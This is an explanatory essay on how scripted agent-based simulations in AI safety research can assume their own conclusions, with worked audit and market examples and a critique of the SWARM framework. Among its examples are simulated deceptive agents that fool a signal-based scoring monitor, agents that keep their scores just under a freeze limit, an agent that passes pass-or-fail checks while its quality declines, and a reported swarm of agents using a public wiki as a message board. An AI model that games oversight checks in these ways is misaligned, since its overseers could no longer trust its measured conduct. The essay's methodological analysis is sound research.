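# When scripted agent simulations assume the conclusions their safety results report

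## Scripted agents, learned agents and what a safety simulation reports

An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which many separate agents act by rules and a researcher measures what happens to the whole population. The agents may stand for people, firms, animals or AI systems. Srbljinović and Škunca (2003), in *An Introduction to Agent Based Modelling and Simulation of Social Processes*, describe the basic idea as writing down how individuals behave and interact, running many of them on a computer, and exploring the consequences for the population.

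The method dates from the 1970s and 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) traces it to Thomas Schelling and James Sakoda's models of social segregation and Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton's work on cooperation. In Schelling's model, members of two groups occupy a grid, and each one moves when too few of its neighbours belong to its own group. Even a mild preference can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods, although division is not part of any agent's rule. Schelling based the preference on intuition and common sense rather than data, as Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator*.

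AI safety researchers have adopted the method. For example, they fill a simulated market with "honest" and "deceptive" programs, impose a rule on it, and report whether harm goes down. The meaning of the result depends a lot on what the agents are, and the word "agent" covers very different kinds of programs.

### The parts of a simulation

The simplest kind of agent is the scripted agent, which follows a decision rule that a researcher wrote and changes only as that rule specifies. Researchers often label each script with a type, such as "honest" or "deceptive", that fixes how the agent behaves. The computer runs only the script, and the wording of the label is for the reader.

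The researcher builds an environment around the agents, which determines who meets whom, what each agent can observe and in what order things happen. Payoffs assign each agent a number for each outcome. A complete description takes more than this. *VISA* (He, 2026), a scheme for writing such models down so that others can rebuild them, uses eight tables, including one for which agent observes which variables and one for the order of events. A very small market is enough to show where the main parts fit.

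### One round of a small market

Suppose a simulated market has four sellers and four buyers. Three sellers are labelled "honest" and one is labelled "deceptive". The honest script ships a sound item 95% of the time and a faulty one otherwise, since honest sellers make mistakes too. The deceptive script ships a sound item only 20% of the time. Both scripts describe every item as sound, and the buyers' script accepts every offer.

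The environment pairs each seller with a buyer at random and sets the price at 1. A sound item is worth 3 to the buyer and costs the seller 0.6 to make, so the buyer gains 2 and the seller gains 0.4. A faulty item is worth nothing and costs nothing to make, so the buyer loses 1 and the seller gains 1. Each payoff is an assumed utility, meaning a number or formula that the researcher chose and did not measure from any real agent.

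Now the program runs a round. For each seller it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and compares it with the number in the script. Suppose the honest sellers draw 0.41, 0.88 and 0.13, all below 0.95, and the deceptive seller draws 0.67, which is above 0.20, so three buyers get sound items and one gets a faulty one. The researcher then computes the outcome measures, the quantities reported as the simulation's results. The harm rate, the share of shipped items that are faulty, is one in four, or 25%. Total welfare, the sum of everybody's payoffs, is 7.2, because each sound trade adds 2.4 and the gain and the loss cancel in the faulty one.

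Different random draws would have produced a different round. A computer's "random" numbers follow a fixed sequence, and a number called the seed sets where the sequence starts, so the same seed gives the same run every time. The documentation for NetLogo, a popular program for building agent-based models, gives an example under the *random-seed* command. With the seed set to 47822, the program draws 50 and then 35, and after a reset to 47822 it draws 50 and 35 again. Changing the seed changes the run but leaves the model's scripts and payoffs the same. Researchers usually run a model with several seeds and report the average.

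So far the market has no safety rule. We now add one that bars a seller for a set number of rounds after it ships a faulty item. To find out how long the bar should last, a researcher would do a parameter sweep, which means running the model repeatedly while changing one or more settings step by step. NetLogo's *Behavior Space* tool automates this. Sweeps can grow quickly, and the tool's guide gives the example of a model of flashing fireflies that has only four settings but about six million combinations. The small market needs only four combinations. Over many rounds, its averages settle as follows.

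| Rounds barred after a faulty item | Harm rate | Total welfare per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.8% | 7.3 |
| 1 | 17.2% | 6.8 |
| 2 | 14.3% | 6.4 |
| 5 | 10.8% | 5.6 |

A study of this market could report that stricter rules reduce harm but also lead to somewhat less trade. Anyone can check these figures with pencil and paper. But Srbljinović and Škunca explain that most agent-based models usually have too many agents and interactions for anyone to deduce the result mathematically, so people run the program instead.

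### Four kinds of agent

All the agents in the small market are scripted. Scripted agents typically follow if-then rules. *MLC-Agent* (2025), a study that compares ways of building simulated agents, treats scripted agents as a natural baseline because their behaviour is explicit and predictable.

Some scripted agents adapt to a degree. The well-known tit-for-tat strategy cooperates at first and then copies whatever its partner did last. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) presents SWARM, a framework for simulated agent economies in which one type of adversarial agent behaves well briefly after the system freezes it out, then returns to exploitation. Such agents are still scripted because they react to events only in ways that their author foresaw and wrote down.

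A learned agent acquires its behaviour through training. In reinforcement learning, the researcher specifies a reward but not the behaviour. The program tries actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that led to more reward. *Economic World Model* (2026) lists economic studies of this kind, including work on pricing and on tax policy where simulated households and governments adapt to each other.

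The difference matters even in the small market. Suppose all four sellers are learners that choose the quality of each item and whose reward is their average profit per round. With no bar, faulty items earn 1 per round and sound ones earn 0.4, so a learner that finds the most profitable behaviour ships only faulty items. A one-round bar forces it to sit out every other round, which lowers its average to 0.5, still more than 0.4. A two-round bar lowers the average to 0.33, so sound items become more profitable, and they remain so under longer bars. The harm rate is therefore 100% with no bar or a one-round bar and zero with a two-round bar, whereas in the scripted market it fell gradually from 23.8% to 17.2% to 14.3%. The researcher doesn't label these sellers honest or deceptive, but still influences the result by setting the payoffs. If a sound item cost 0.4 to make instead of 0.6, a one-round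 bar would be enough to make sound items more profitable.

The last group is language models. The program describes the situation in words, and the model replies with an action. Its behaviour also comes from training, but most of that training predates the simulation. *Eco3S* (2026) notes that such agents draw on this earlier knowledge and need no explicit reward signal, whereas reinforcement learners need extensive practice in the environment and an engineered reward.

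A researcher can still build a lot into a language-model agent by giving it a persona, a description of the character it should play. The market prompt in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes the agent as a self-interested trader and adds: "You have no loyalty to other agents and no obligation to cooperate." The same prompt also states the agent's assumed utility, which rises by 3 for each unit it consumes of the goods it needs and falls by 1 for each unit it produces of its own good. Without a persona, the model gets the rules and current state of the game, and its behaviour depends more on its training. Even a persona does not determine behaviour as a script does, since two models may play the same self-interested trader quite differently.

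Many simulations combine scripted rules with language models. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) describes a version of Schelling's model in which one agent asks a language model whether its neighbours are similar to it, while all the others apply the ordinary rule. The language model makes only that comparison, and Schelling's original dynamics still determine whether the agent is content with its neighbourhood. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a central design question is how much behaviour to leave to language models and how much to write as rules.

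Scripted and learned agents are also awkward to compare. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) tested rule-based agents and language models on the same sustainability game in the same simulated environment. The rule-based agents had explicit numbers for how much they preferred producing or attacking. Language models have no equivalent parameters, so the researchers could match the environments but not the agents' behavioural settings.

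### Why safety researchers simulate

In early 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) described populations of advanced AI agents as still rare and often confined to tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses, so there was little to observe outside simulations. The paper called for more open-ended simulations and for studies of how well simulations match real deployments.

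Since then, groups of agents have appeared outside planned experiments. *Flag Game* (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents turned a public German wiki into a message board and exchanged tactics there during May and June 2026. Episodes like this are a reason to study agent populations, but also a reason not to do it by releasing one and watching. A live test of a market with deceptive sellers, for example, would require real people to be deceived. Xue and colleagues note that experiments on social systems more generally can cost too much, be illegal, or endanger the people who live in those systems.

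A simulation avoids all that and is cheap to run. Aiersilan and Savitt ran their primary experiments on an ordinary laptop. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that governments should use simulation to test AI regulations before they take effect, because it lets them explore possible futures without real-world consequences. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), which presents an open-source market of language-model agents, likewise calls for robust testing before deployment.

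A simulation also gives researchers a degree of control that no real economy offers. *Describing simulation experiments* (Grimm, 2020), a supplement to a widely used reporting standard, compares simulation models to virtual laboratories, where the experimenter usually keeps most settings constant and varies one or a few. A researcher can run the small market with and without the bar, on the same seeds, and know that nothing else was different.

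These are good reasons to simulate, but they don't establish what the results can be used for. Srbljinović and Škunca insist that the main purpose of agent-based models in social science is explanation rather than prediction. They treat the models as thought experiments carried out with the help of a computer. But someone choosing a safety rule for real AI agents wants something closer to a prediction.

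Most safety research of this sort falls into three families. The first simulates economies of agents under governance rules such as taxes, audits and temporary bans. Examples are SWARM and *Agent Bazaar* (2026). In *Agent Bazaar*, the sellers and buyers are language models, and the researchers finetuned some of them to behave well. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) is closely related and uses a simulated town of language-model agents to compare preventing crimes with punishing them. The second family models AI development races as games in which developers choose between working safely and working fast, and the modeller sets the payoffs for winning and for disaster. The third tests a safeguard against a scripted adversary, an attacker whose plan the researcher wrote in advance, and reports how often the safeguard holds.

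Much of this work reports that harm was lower under a particular rule. That may be accurate for the scripted agents in the program. But people worry about learned agents, whose decision rules no one wrote out, and the result may not hold for them. Aiersilan and Savitt say that whether findings "transfer to non-scripted agents" is a central question for any simulation-based safety framework.

Learned agents do not all respond to a rule in the same way. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) tested seven populations of AI models in the same 228 situations under five different rules, across 33,924 games. The rule that was safest for one population could be the least safe for another.

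## What it means for a simulation to assume its conclusion

A computer running a simulation, however large, only carries out a program that a researcher wrote, so it can seem that no simulation could discover anything.

### The argument that nothing new comes out

A sceptic can put the worry as an argument in three steps.

1. A program's output follows from its code and its inputs, including the seed.
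2. The code and inputs state the researcher's assumptions.
3. So the output contains nothing that the assumptions did not already contain.

If this is right, a simulated audit that reduces simulated harm only repeats what its author believed about audits beforehand.

Beisbart and Norton (2012) argue in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments* that simulations could give us knowledge of the world only by observing it, as experimenters do, or by reasoning from what we already know. A simulation has no contact with the system it represents, so it must work by reasoning. Whatever we learn from it about that system therefore depends on knowledge that someone put in at the start.

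Simulations that use random draws are no exception, even though nobody knows in advance what a draw will be. Beisbart and Norton point out that individual draws hardly affect the result of a good simulation. They had a computer pick random numbers x between 0 and 1 and average the values of √(1 − x²). The exact average is π/4, or about 0.7854. With 100 draws, one seed gave 0.816 and another 0.773. With 10,000 draws, the same two seeds gave 0.785 and 0.787. Although the seeds produced different draws, both answers approached the value fixed by the formula.

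*How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?* (Beisbart, 2012) sets out the reasoning in a single simulation run, using the example of a pendulum with friction and a periodic push. Two premises give the pendulum's starting angle and speed. Two more specify how the angle and speed at each moment follow from their values a moment earlier. The program applies these rules repeatedly, and the conclusion is a list of angles and speeds. The small market has the same form. Its scripts, payoffs and random draws are the premises, and a harm rate of 25% in the first round is the conclusion.

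Advocates of the method accept this too. Epstein (2006), in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*, presents agent-based modelling as a distinctive way of doing social science, but agrees that "each run is itself a deduction". Some philosophers disagree. *Why computer simulations are not inferences* argues that simulations are better seen as "surrogate experiments", which researchers knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of system. But it grants that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments, which is all the sceptic's first step requires. Calling simulations surrogate experiments wouldn't reassure a safety researcher anyway, since scripted agents may well be the wrong kind of system for learning about trained ones.

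The second step is only roughly true, because the output can reflect things the researcher never believed or even noticed. Researchers put many things into a program without thinking of them as assumptions, such as the order in which agents act or the number of rounds in a run. Computer arithmetic can also affect the output. Beisbart notes that a computer adding ten billion and one ten-billionth may return exactly ten billion.

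### Why the argument proves too much

The main problem is in the third step, because "contains" has two meanings. Euclid's axioms contain every theorem of his geometry in the sense that they logically imply them, but someone can know the axioms without knowing the theorems. If the third step justified dismissing simulations, it would equally justify dismissing mathematics.

Beisbart and Norton mention Thomas Hales's proof of Kepler's conjecture, which concerns how densely spheres can be packed. Hales used a computer to solve about 100,000 optimisation problems, and twelve referees who examined the proof over four years still could not confirm every part of it. The answer had always followed from the axioms of mathematics, but people still had to work it out. Beisbart and Norton say that reasoning can produce new knowledge simply because nobody knew the results before. *Experiments, Simulations,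 and Epistemic Privilege* (2022) likewise rejects the general claim that simulations cannot surprise us the way experiments can.

All correct results of a simulation follow from its assumptions, so that alone can't be a fault. Whether there is a fault depends on which assumptions produce them and how the researcher reports the results.

Beisbart's account gives the proper form of a simulation result: if the premises hold, so does the conclusion. Scientists often leave out the "if" part, which is fine when nobody disputes the premises. An astronomer who simulates an asteroid's path can say that a planet will capture it without stating the law of gravity, because readers already accept that law. Most of them didn't know what would happen to the asteroid.

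Suppose a researcher assumes in a simulation that audits catch deceptive agents, then reports that audits reduce harm. A reader who doubts this result probably does so because they doubt that audits catch deceptive agents, and the simulation gives them no reason to change their mind. This suggests that a simulation assumes its conclusion when anyone who doubted the conclusion would have just as much reason to doubt one of the assumptions.

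By this definition, the fault depends partly on the audience and partly on what the researcher claims. A researcher can reasonably say, "If audits catch half of all deceptive agents, harm falls by this much." The problem arises when the abstract reports the fall in harm without stating the assumption about audits.

### An audit that works by assumption

Suppose a simulated economy has 100 agents, each of which makes one deal per round. The 80 honest agents do harm in 5% of their deals, and the 20 deceptive agents do harm in 50%. On average, the honest agents cause 4 harmful deals per round and the deceptive agents cause 10, so the harm rate is 14%.

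The researcher now adds an audit and assumes it removes half of the deceptive agents. That leaves 90 agents and an average of 9 harmful deals, so the harm rate falls to 10%. The paper reports that auditing cuts harm by 29%.

Another researcher thinks deception is hard to detect and assumes that the audit removes only a tenth of the deceptive agents. That leaves 98 agents and 13 harmful deals, a harm rate of 13.3%. The researcher's paper reports that auditing cuts harm by only 5%.

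The two papers report different effects of auditing because their researchers assumed different detection rates. If d is the share of deceptive agents that the audit removes, the harm rate is (14 − 10d) / (100 − 20d). Each simulation only calculates this harm rate from the d its researcher chose, so neither paper has studied auditing itself.

This would be harder to see in a real study, where the agents might have names, reputations and positions on a map, and the program might run for thousands of rounds. But if none of those details changes whom the audit removes or how often the others do harm, the average stays the same. A reader can check for this by finding which parts of the program could change the reported number, then trying to calculate the number from those parts alone.

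The researcher could improve the model by deriving the detection rate from how often the agents do harm, instead of choosing it. Suppose the auditor checks one past deal of each agent, chosen at random, and removes the agent if that deal did harm. On average this removes 10 deceptive agents and 4 honest ones that made a mistake in the checked deal. The remaining 86 agents do harm in 10.2% of their deals.

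This model also assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful deal it sees and that deceptive agents can't alter their records. But these assumptions are easier to investigate than an assumed detection rate. For example, someone could give real auditors deals with known outcomes and count their mistakes.

### Four kinds of result

The first version of the audit is an example of a stipulated result, which follows from a model's definitions and accounting rules without anyone having to run the model. Other results depend on their assumptions less directly. To help tell them apart, we can ask whether the result can be derived on paper and whether it reverses when we deny the assumption behind it.

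A stipulated result is easy to derive on paper, and it changes when the assumption changes. For example, if the audit removed honest and deceptive agents at equal rates, its effect on the harm rate would be exactly zero.

A result may also rest on one contested assumption without simply restating it. In the small market with learning sellers, for example, whether a one-round bar stops the sellers from cheating depends on what a sound item costs to make. The threshold is a cost of 0.5, and finding it takes a little reasoning about what the sellers would do. A critic who thinks the true cost is below 0.5 will reach the opposite conclusion from the same model, so the author should report the threshold as well as the result on one side of it.

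Artefacts are harder to spot because they come from assumptions the modeller thought did not matter. Suppose the learning sellers face a two-round bar, which ought to keep them honest, but the researcher saves computing time by ending each run after five rounds. The sellers can count rounds and want the highest total profit, so they ship sound items in the first four rounds and a faulty one in the fifth, when no rounds remain in which to bar them. The harm rate is 20%, and making the bar longer doesn't lower it. The researcher might conclude that even severe penalties cannot eliminate bad behaviour. With runs of 100 rounds, the harm rate would be 1%. The only difference is the run length, which the paper might mention in an appendix. Published models contain artefacts too, some of which went unnoticed for years.

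Finally, some results follow from the assumptions in ways that nobody could have foreseen. Schelling's model of segregation is the standard example. In one version, 69 blue and 69 orange agents start in random places on a 13-by-16 grid, and each wants at least 45% of its neighbours to share its colour. At the start, about half of a typical agent's neighbours share its colour. By the end of a run, usually more than 75% do.

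This number would be very hard to derive on paper. Strong segregation also appears with other rules for moving, with emptier or fuller grids, and with thresholds anywhere from 35% to 50%, so the result doesn't depend on one particular setup. The pattern does disappear if the agents have no preference for neighbours of their own colour. But this doesn't make the argument circular, because people who doubted that mild preferences could divide a city had no particular reason to doubt that such preferences exist.

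| Kind of result | Can we derive it on paper? | What happens when we deny the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Stipulated result | Yes, in a line or two | The result moves in step with it |
| Result that rests on one contested assumption | Sometimes | The result reverses within the range that people disagree about |
| Artefact | Usually only after someone finds the cause | The result vanishes or reverses when a "minor" detail changes |
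| Unforeseen consequence | Not in practice | The result survives changes of detail and needs only assumptions that readers accept |

The boundaries are not sharp. Whether a result can be derived on paper depends on who is deriving it, and an artefact becomes easy to derive once someone has explained it. A result can also belong in two rows. For example, a simulation might reveal a surprising consequence of an assumption that half the field rejects, in which case both the surprise and the objection are legitimate.

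### What growing a pattern shows

Epstein, whose motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence," offers the best-known defence of simulations with hand-written rules. Epstein thinks we can explain a large-scale pattern, such as an unequal distribution of wealth, only by showing how individuals who follow local rules could produce it. This means putting the agents in their environment, letting them interact and seeing whether the pattern appears. An equation that describes the pattern is not enough, and neither is a proof that it would persist once it existed.

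If the pattern does appear, the simulation has shown that the rules are sufficient to produce it, which Epstein calls generative sufficiency. This is a real achievement when people had thought the rules were too simple, or the agents too short-sighted, to produce it. Even though the modeller chose the rules, it was not obvious that they would produce the pattern.

Epstein's motto means that growing a pattern is necessary for explaining it, but people often misread it to mean that growing the pattern is enough. Epstein cautions that rules that produce a pattern are only a candidate explanation, and can be a bad one. His example is Barnsley's fern, a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing picture of a black spleenwort fern. No plant grows in the order the procedure draws, which is the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, then more of the tip.

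Epstein (2023), in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, distinguishes what a model posits from what it explains. Every model has to posit some things, which the modeller puts in by hand, and there is nothing wrong with that. The first audit model posits the detection rate, so it cannot explain why audits work or give evidence that they do. The version with the inspected deals generates a detection rate, but it posits how well the auditor can see.

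A more serious difficulty is that many different sets of rules can produce the same pattern. A second economy of 100 agents might have no deceivers, only equally careless agents who each do harm in 14% of their deals. Its overall harm rate would be the same as in the economy with 20 deceivers, so a researcher could reproduce an observed rate of 14% with either model.

The auditor again checks one past deal of each agent, and removes 14 agents on average in both economies. The harm rate falls to 10.2% in the economy with deceivers but stays at 14% in the careless economy, because the remaining agents are just as careless as those removed. Two models that produce the same results before a rule is introduced can therefore predict quite different effects from it.

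Epstein's answer to rival models is to collect evidence about individuals, for example in a psychology laboratory. The later essay calls having several such models "an embarrassment of riches, not an embarrassment". Here the evidence would be easy to get, because the auditor could check a second deal by each of the 14 agents it caught. About 37% of those deals would be harmful if deceivers are present, compared with 14% if everyone is equally careless. The check has to use real deals, because running either simulation again will not settle which one is right.

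Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, find the same problem in recent simulations built from language models. They borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver: two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. Zhao and colleagues report that many papers test whether a simulation's output looks believable, which tests whether it reproduces a pattern. Some researchers then use the simulation to test interventions, as though they had shown that it produces the pattern the way reality does. A safety rule is an intervention, so this criticism applies to simulations that compare rules.

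*Generativism*, an essay on the blog Understanding Society, argues that a model of civil unrest with a few stylised traits, such as fear and discontent, cannot show how those traits generate real unrest, because real unrest comes from everything that is true of the people involved, including the organisations they belong to. Adding more detail about individuals will sometimes change the overall pattern a lot. This objection seems right when someone claims that a model has found the actual cause. It does not refute Epstein's more modest claim that a model can offer a candidate explanation, which can be worth having before anyone knows whether it is true.

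### Using a model to refute a claim

Simulations with unrealistic agents are most useful for refuting claims. In Schelling's model, neighbourhoods become sharply divided without deliberate policy or strong prejudice, although many people had believed that one or the other was necessary. The model therefore shows that we can't infer strong prejudice from segregation alone, though it doesn't show why any actual city is segregated.

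A well-known market model works the same way. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated an auction in which the traders made random offers, subject only to a rule against trading at a loss. The market still captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as markets with human traders did. Real traders don't behave randomly, but the model showed that a market's efficiency doesn't prove its traders are clever.

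This sort of refutation works only if the people who hold the belief would accept the assumptions that drive the result. Otherwise, they can blame the model. If the belief is only that something usually happens, a single counterexample isn't enough. The model has to produce the contrary result reliably and across a wide range of conditions, as Schelling's does.

Beisbart mentions another way false assumptions can be informative. If a simulation leads to a conclusion we know is false, at least one of its premises must be false too. Epstein adds that it can be hard to tell which one, since the fault may be in the agents' rules or in a background condition.

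Rubin, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, defends using highly simplified models in policymaking on related grounds. Such models can provide counterexamples to factual claims underlying a policy and reveal potential pitfalls in a proposal. Even the crude audit model can do this. Suppose an official says that removing agents through audits can only reduce harm. If the audit removes a tenth of the deceptive agents and, through false accusations, a fifth of the honest ones, 18 deceptive agents and 64 honest ones remain, and the harm rate rises from 14% to 14.9%.

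The official made a claim about what audits can do, so our example disproves it even though the agents were scripted and we invented the error rates. If the official claims instead that audits usually reduce harm, the example is not enough to disprove that. We would need to know how often real auditors accuse honest agents, and we can't get that number from the model.

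## Type labels that fix the result: the SWARM simulations

SWARM is Aiersilan and Savitt's framework for simulated agent economies. Their main experiments ran seven scenarios, with five seeds each, to study rules such as taxes, audits and temporary freezes. They published the formulas, the agents' scripts and detailed results, so a reader can work out where many of the findings come from.

### How SWARM scores a deal

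Agents in SWARM propose deals to one another and accept or reject them. SWARM then uses three steps to estimate p, the probability that a deal is good, rather than simply marking the deal as good or bad.

1. The program records four signals: how much progress the deal made on a task, how much rework it needed, how often a verifier rejected the work, and how much engagement it drew.
2. It combines the signals into a weighted score. By default, task progress has a weight of 0.4 and the other three signals have 0.2 each. The software's package page, *SWARM* (Savitt, 2026), gives the score's range as −1 to 1.
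3. It turns the score v into a probability with an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−kv)). The constant k sets how steep the curve is, and Aiersilan and Savitt use k = 2.

Suppose each signal also runs from −1 to 1, where higher is better. A deal with 0.8 for task progress, 0.5 for rework, 0.5 for verification and 0 for engagement has a score of 0.52, so p is 0.74. A score of zero gives a p of 0.5, the best possible score gives only 0.88, and the worst gives 0.12.

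Toxicity, SWARM's measure of harm, is the average of 1 − p over accepted deals. Welfare also depends on p, because the agents' payoffs do. If a good deal gains s⁺ and a bad one loses s⁻, the expected surplus is p·s⁺ − (1 − p)·s⁻. The baseline scenario uses s⁺ = 2 and s⁻ = 1, so a deal with p = 0.7 has an expected surplus of 1.1, which the two parties share.

The deal also does expected harm of (1 − p)·h to everyone else, which is 0.6 at the baseline value h = 2. The setting ρ (rho) determines how much of this harm the program subtracts from the agents' payoffs. Taxes and penalties also reduce payoffs, and a good reputation raises them.

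The program calculates p from the signals and then calculates both toxicity and welfare from p. It never checks whether a deal was actually good. The results therefore depend heavily on the signals the agents produce, and the scripts specify those signals.

### Types defined by their signals

The paper's appendix describes seven types of agent, mostly by the signals they produce.

| Type | What the script does |
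|---|---|
| Honest | Draws task progress from a bell curve around 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and keeps rework and rejections near zero |
| Opportunistic | Draws task progress around 0.4, with much more variation, and needs about one round of rework per deal |
| Deceptive | Produces high engagement and little rework, but almost no task progress |
| Adversarial | Produces negative task progress and many rejections |
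| Adaptive adversarial | Does the same, but briefly produces positive progress after a freeze |
| Cautious | Deals only with partners whose history is spotless, and in one version copies what they do |
| Threshold dancer | Adjusts its signals until p is just above the level that would get it frozen |

The type labels and the outcome measure are based on the same variables. The result that deals by honest agents are less toxic than deals by adversarial agents is stipulated, because "honest" is the name for a script with high task progress, and task progress has the most weight in p.

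The honest script also sets a minimum toxicity. With the default weights, Aiersilan and Savitt report an average p of 0.742 for honest agents, so an economy of only honest agents would have a toxicity of about 0.26. The baseline scenario's toxicity is 0.300. The project's home page, *SWARM*, treats anything above 0.3 as a sign of serious problems, but that threshold is only about 0.04 higher than the toxicity of an all-honest economy.

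The scripts also help explain a result about the circuit breaker, a rule that freezes an agent when its recent toxicity exceeds a limit. Aiersilan and Savitt tried limits from 0.20 to 0.80 and found that 0.35 worked best, with a toxicity of 0.300, compared with 0.335 at the strictest limit and 0.327 at the loosest. They describe the strictest limit as overly aggressive. The honest script's average toxicity is 0.26, so a breaker set at 0.20 would freeze typical honest agents. A limit of 0.35 avoids freezing most of them and can still freeze more toxic agents. If the script had given honest agents lower task progress, the best limit would probably have been higher.

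Threshold dancers are an even clearer case. The scenario that contains them had the highest reported welfare, 354.80, but its toxicity was 0.353 and it failed the paper's success criteria on every seed. The paper concludes that fixed limits "create exploitable boundaries". But the dancer's script starts with the limit and adjusts the signals until p clears it, so the dancer can't fail to find the boundary. Agents that had to discover the limit by trial and error would be a better test of how exploitable it is.

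It is also unclear what the dancers were exploiting. According to the discussion, they stayed just under a toxicity limit of about 0.35, but the listed setting for that scenario is 0.80. In the circuit-breaker tests, limits of 0.65 and 0.80 produced identical results, which suggests that neither limit froze any agents and that the dancers would have had little to exploit at 0.80.

A companion experiment illustrates a similar point more usefully. A simulated agent let its quality slip in phases labelled farming, drifting and degraded. Over 579 interactions it cut its costs by 98% and still passed every pass-or-fail check, while measures based on p detected the decline. This is a good counterexample to the belief that pass-or-fail checks are enough. It doesn't show how often real agents would decline in that way, or whether they would do so without changing the signals that go into p.

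### A weight check that could hardly fail

To check whether their choice of weights mattered, Aiersilan and Savitt compared the average p of honest and adversarial agents under three sets of weights. The average was far higher for honest agents each time, and Aiersilan and Savitt take this as evidence that the ranking of interactions is stable.

The ranking had almost no chance of changing. An honest agent's task progress would have to fall eight standard deviations below its average to reach zero, and adversarial progress is always below zero. Adversarial agents also have more rejections, so nearly any set of positive weights will rank honest agents first.

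Deceptive agents would be a harder test because they do well on some signals. The deal from earlier, with signals of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, can serve as the honest one. A deceptive deal might have task progress of 0 and engagement of 1, with the other signals unchanged. We invented these numbers to fit the descriptions of the types.

| Weight on task progress | Honest agents (reported) | Adversarial agents (reported) | Honest deal (invented) | Deceptive deal (invented) |
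|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.681 | 0.150 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 0.40 | 0.742 | 0.098 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.865 | 0.034 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

With equal weights, the deceptive deal gets a higher p than the honest one. So the paper's three sets of weights could have been a serious test if the paper had compared honest agents with deceptive ones.

Even under the default weights, the program rates the deceptive deal 69% likely to be good, although the deal made no progress. The program then uses that number to calculate toxicity and welfare, so an agent that gets a high score through deception also makes the economy look safer and richer.

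Two of the averages reported for adversarial agents, 0.098 and 0.034, are lower than the documented range and curve allow. If scores can't go below −1 and k is 2, then p can't go below 0.12. The check must have used a different range or a different curve.

### Charging agents for the harm they do

Economists often recommend making people pay for the harm they cause others, as with a tax on pollution, so that they have a reason to cause less. Aiersilan and Savitt tested this idea by raising ρ from 0 to 1. The last column of the table below is this report's addition, and the reasoning behind it follows.

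| ρ | Toxicity | Welfare | How many times welfare counts the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.3150 | 262.14 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3150 | 229.18 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3150 | 163.24 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.3150 | 97.32 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3150 | 31.38 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.3150 | −67.51 | 2 |

The paper's "key finding" is that charging for harm barely affects toxicity while welfare steadily falls. Toxicity is the same to four decimal places in every row, and so is its spread across the seeds. The scripts don't depend on payoffs, so the agents make the same deals whatever the charge.

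Welfare falls linearly with ρ, and the formula 262.14 − 329.65ρ gives every figure in the table to within 0.01. Anyone could have calculated the other four rows from the first and last without running the program. Aiersilan and Savitt correctly explain that this is because ρ enters the payoffs as a cost and doesn't change the quality of the deals. But this means the result was stipulated, so it is not evidence of whether charging for harm works on agents that care about their payoffs.

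The SWARM paper concludes from the negative number at the bottom that charging agents for all the harm makes the economy unsustainable. However, its formulas subtract ρ times the harm from each of the two parties' payoffs, so when ρ is 1, the two together are charged for twice the harm.

The table's numbers support this reading. With a toxicity of 0.315 and h = 2, the expected harm per deal is 0.63. If both parties pay for it, each deal costs them a total of 1.26 at ρ = 1, so a total charge of 329.65 means there were about 262 deals. At the baseline payoffs, those deals would have a surplus of 276. A 5% tax, which several of the scenarios use, would reduce this to 262, almost exactly the reported welfare at ρ = 0. If only one party paid, the same charge would require about 523 deals with a surplus of 552, more than twice the reported welfare.

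So the agents already cover all the harm at ρ = 0.5, where welfare is 97.32 and the economy looks sustainable. The *SWARM* home page describes ρ of 0.5 or more as "full externality pricing".

If we count the harm once, welfare is about 97 in every row, because the same deals took place each time. The apparent fall from 262 to −67 comes from first leaving the harm out and then counting it twice.

### The 40% cost of strict governance

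The paper's best-known number is a 40.2% fall in welfare, from 181.38 in the baseline scenario to 108.50 in the strict governance scenario. Toxicity was 0.300 in both. The abstract reports that strict governance reduces welfare by over 40% "without improving safety".

Strict governance adds a 10% tax and a circuit breaker with a limit of 0.35, but that scenario also has a different population and different payoffs from the baseline, so we can't tell how much of the 40% comes from the rules. A good deal gains 2.5 instead of 2, a bad one loses 1.5 instead of 1, and h is 3 instead of 2. A deal with p = 0.7 therefore has a surplus of 1.3 under strict governance and 1.1 in the baseline.

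The other SWARM experiments offer a better comparison because they changed one rule of the strict scenario at a time and kept the population and payoffs the same. Below, "off" for the circuit breaker means a limit of 0.80, which seems never to have frozen any agent.

| Rule | Toxicity, off → on | Welfare, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% transaction tax | 0.294 → 0.300 | 136.2 → 108.5 |
| Circuit breaker at 0.35 | 0.327 → 0.300 | 147.0 → 108.5 |
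| Audits with 25% probability | 0.299 → 0.300 | 111.9 → 108.5 |

Here the circuit breaker does improve safety, lowering toxicity by 8%, but it also reduces welfare by 26%. People could reasonably disagree about whether that tradeoff is worthwhile. The tax reduces welfare by 20% and slightly increases toxicity. Someone choosing rules for this economy would at least consider keeping the breaker and dropping the tax, an option that the headline comparison obscures.

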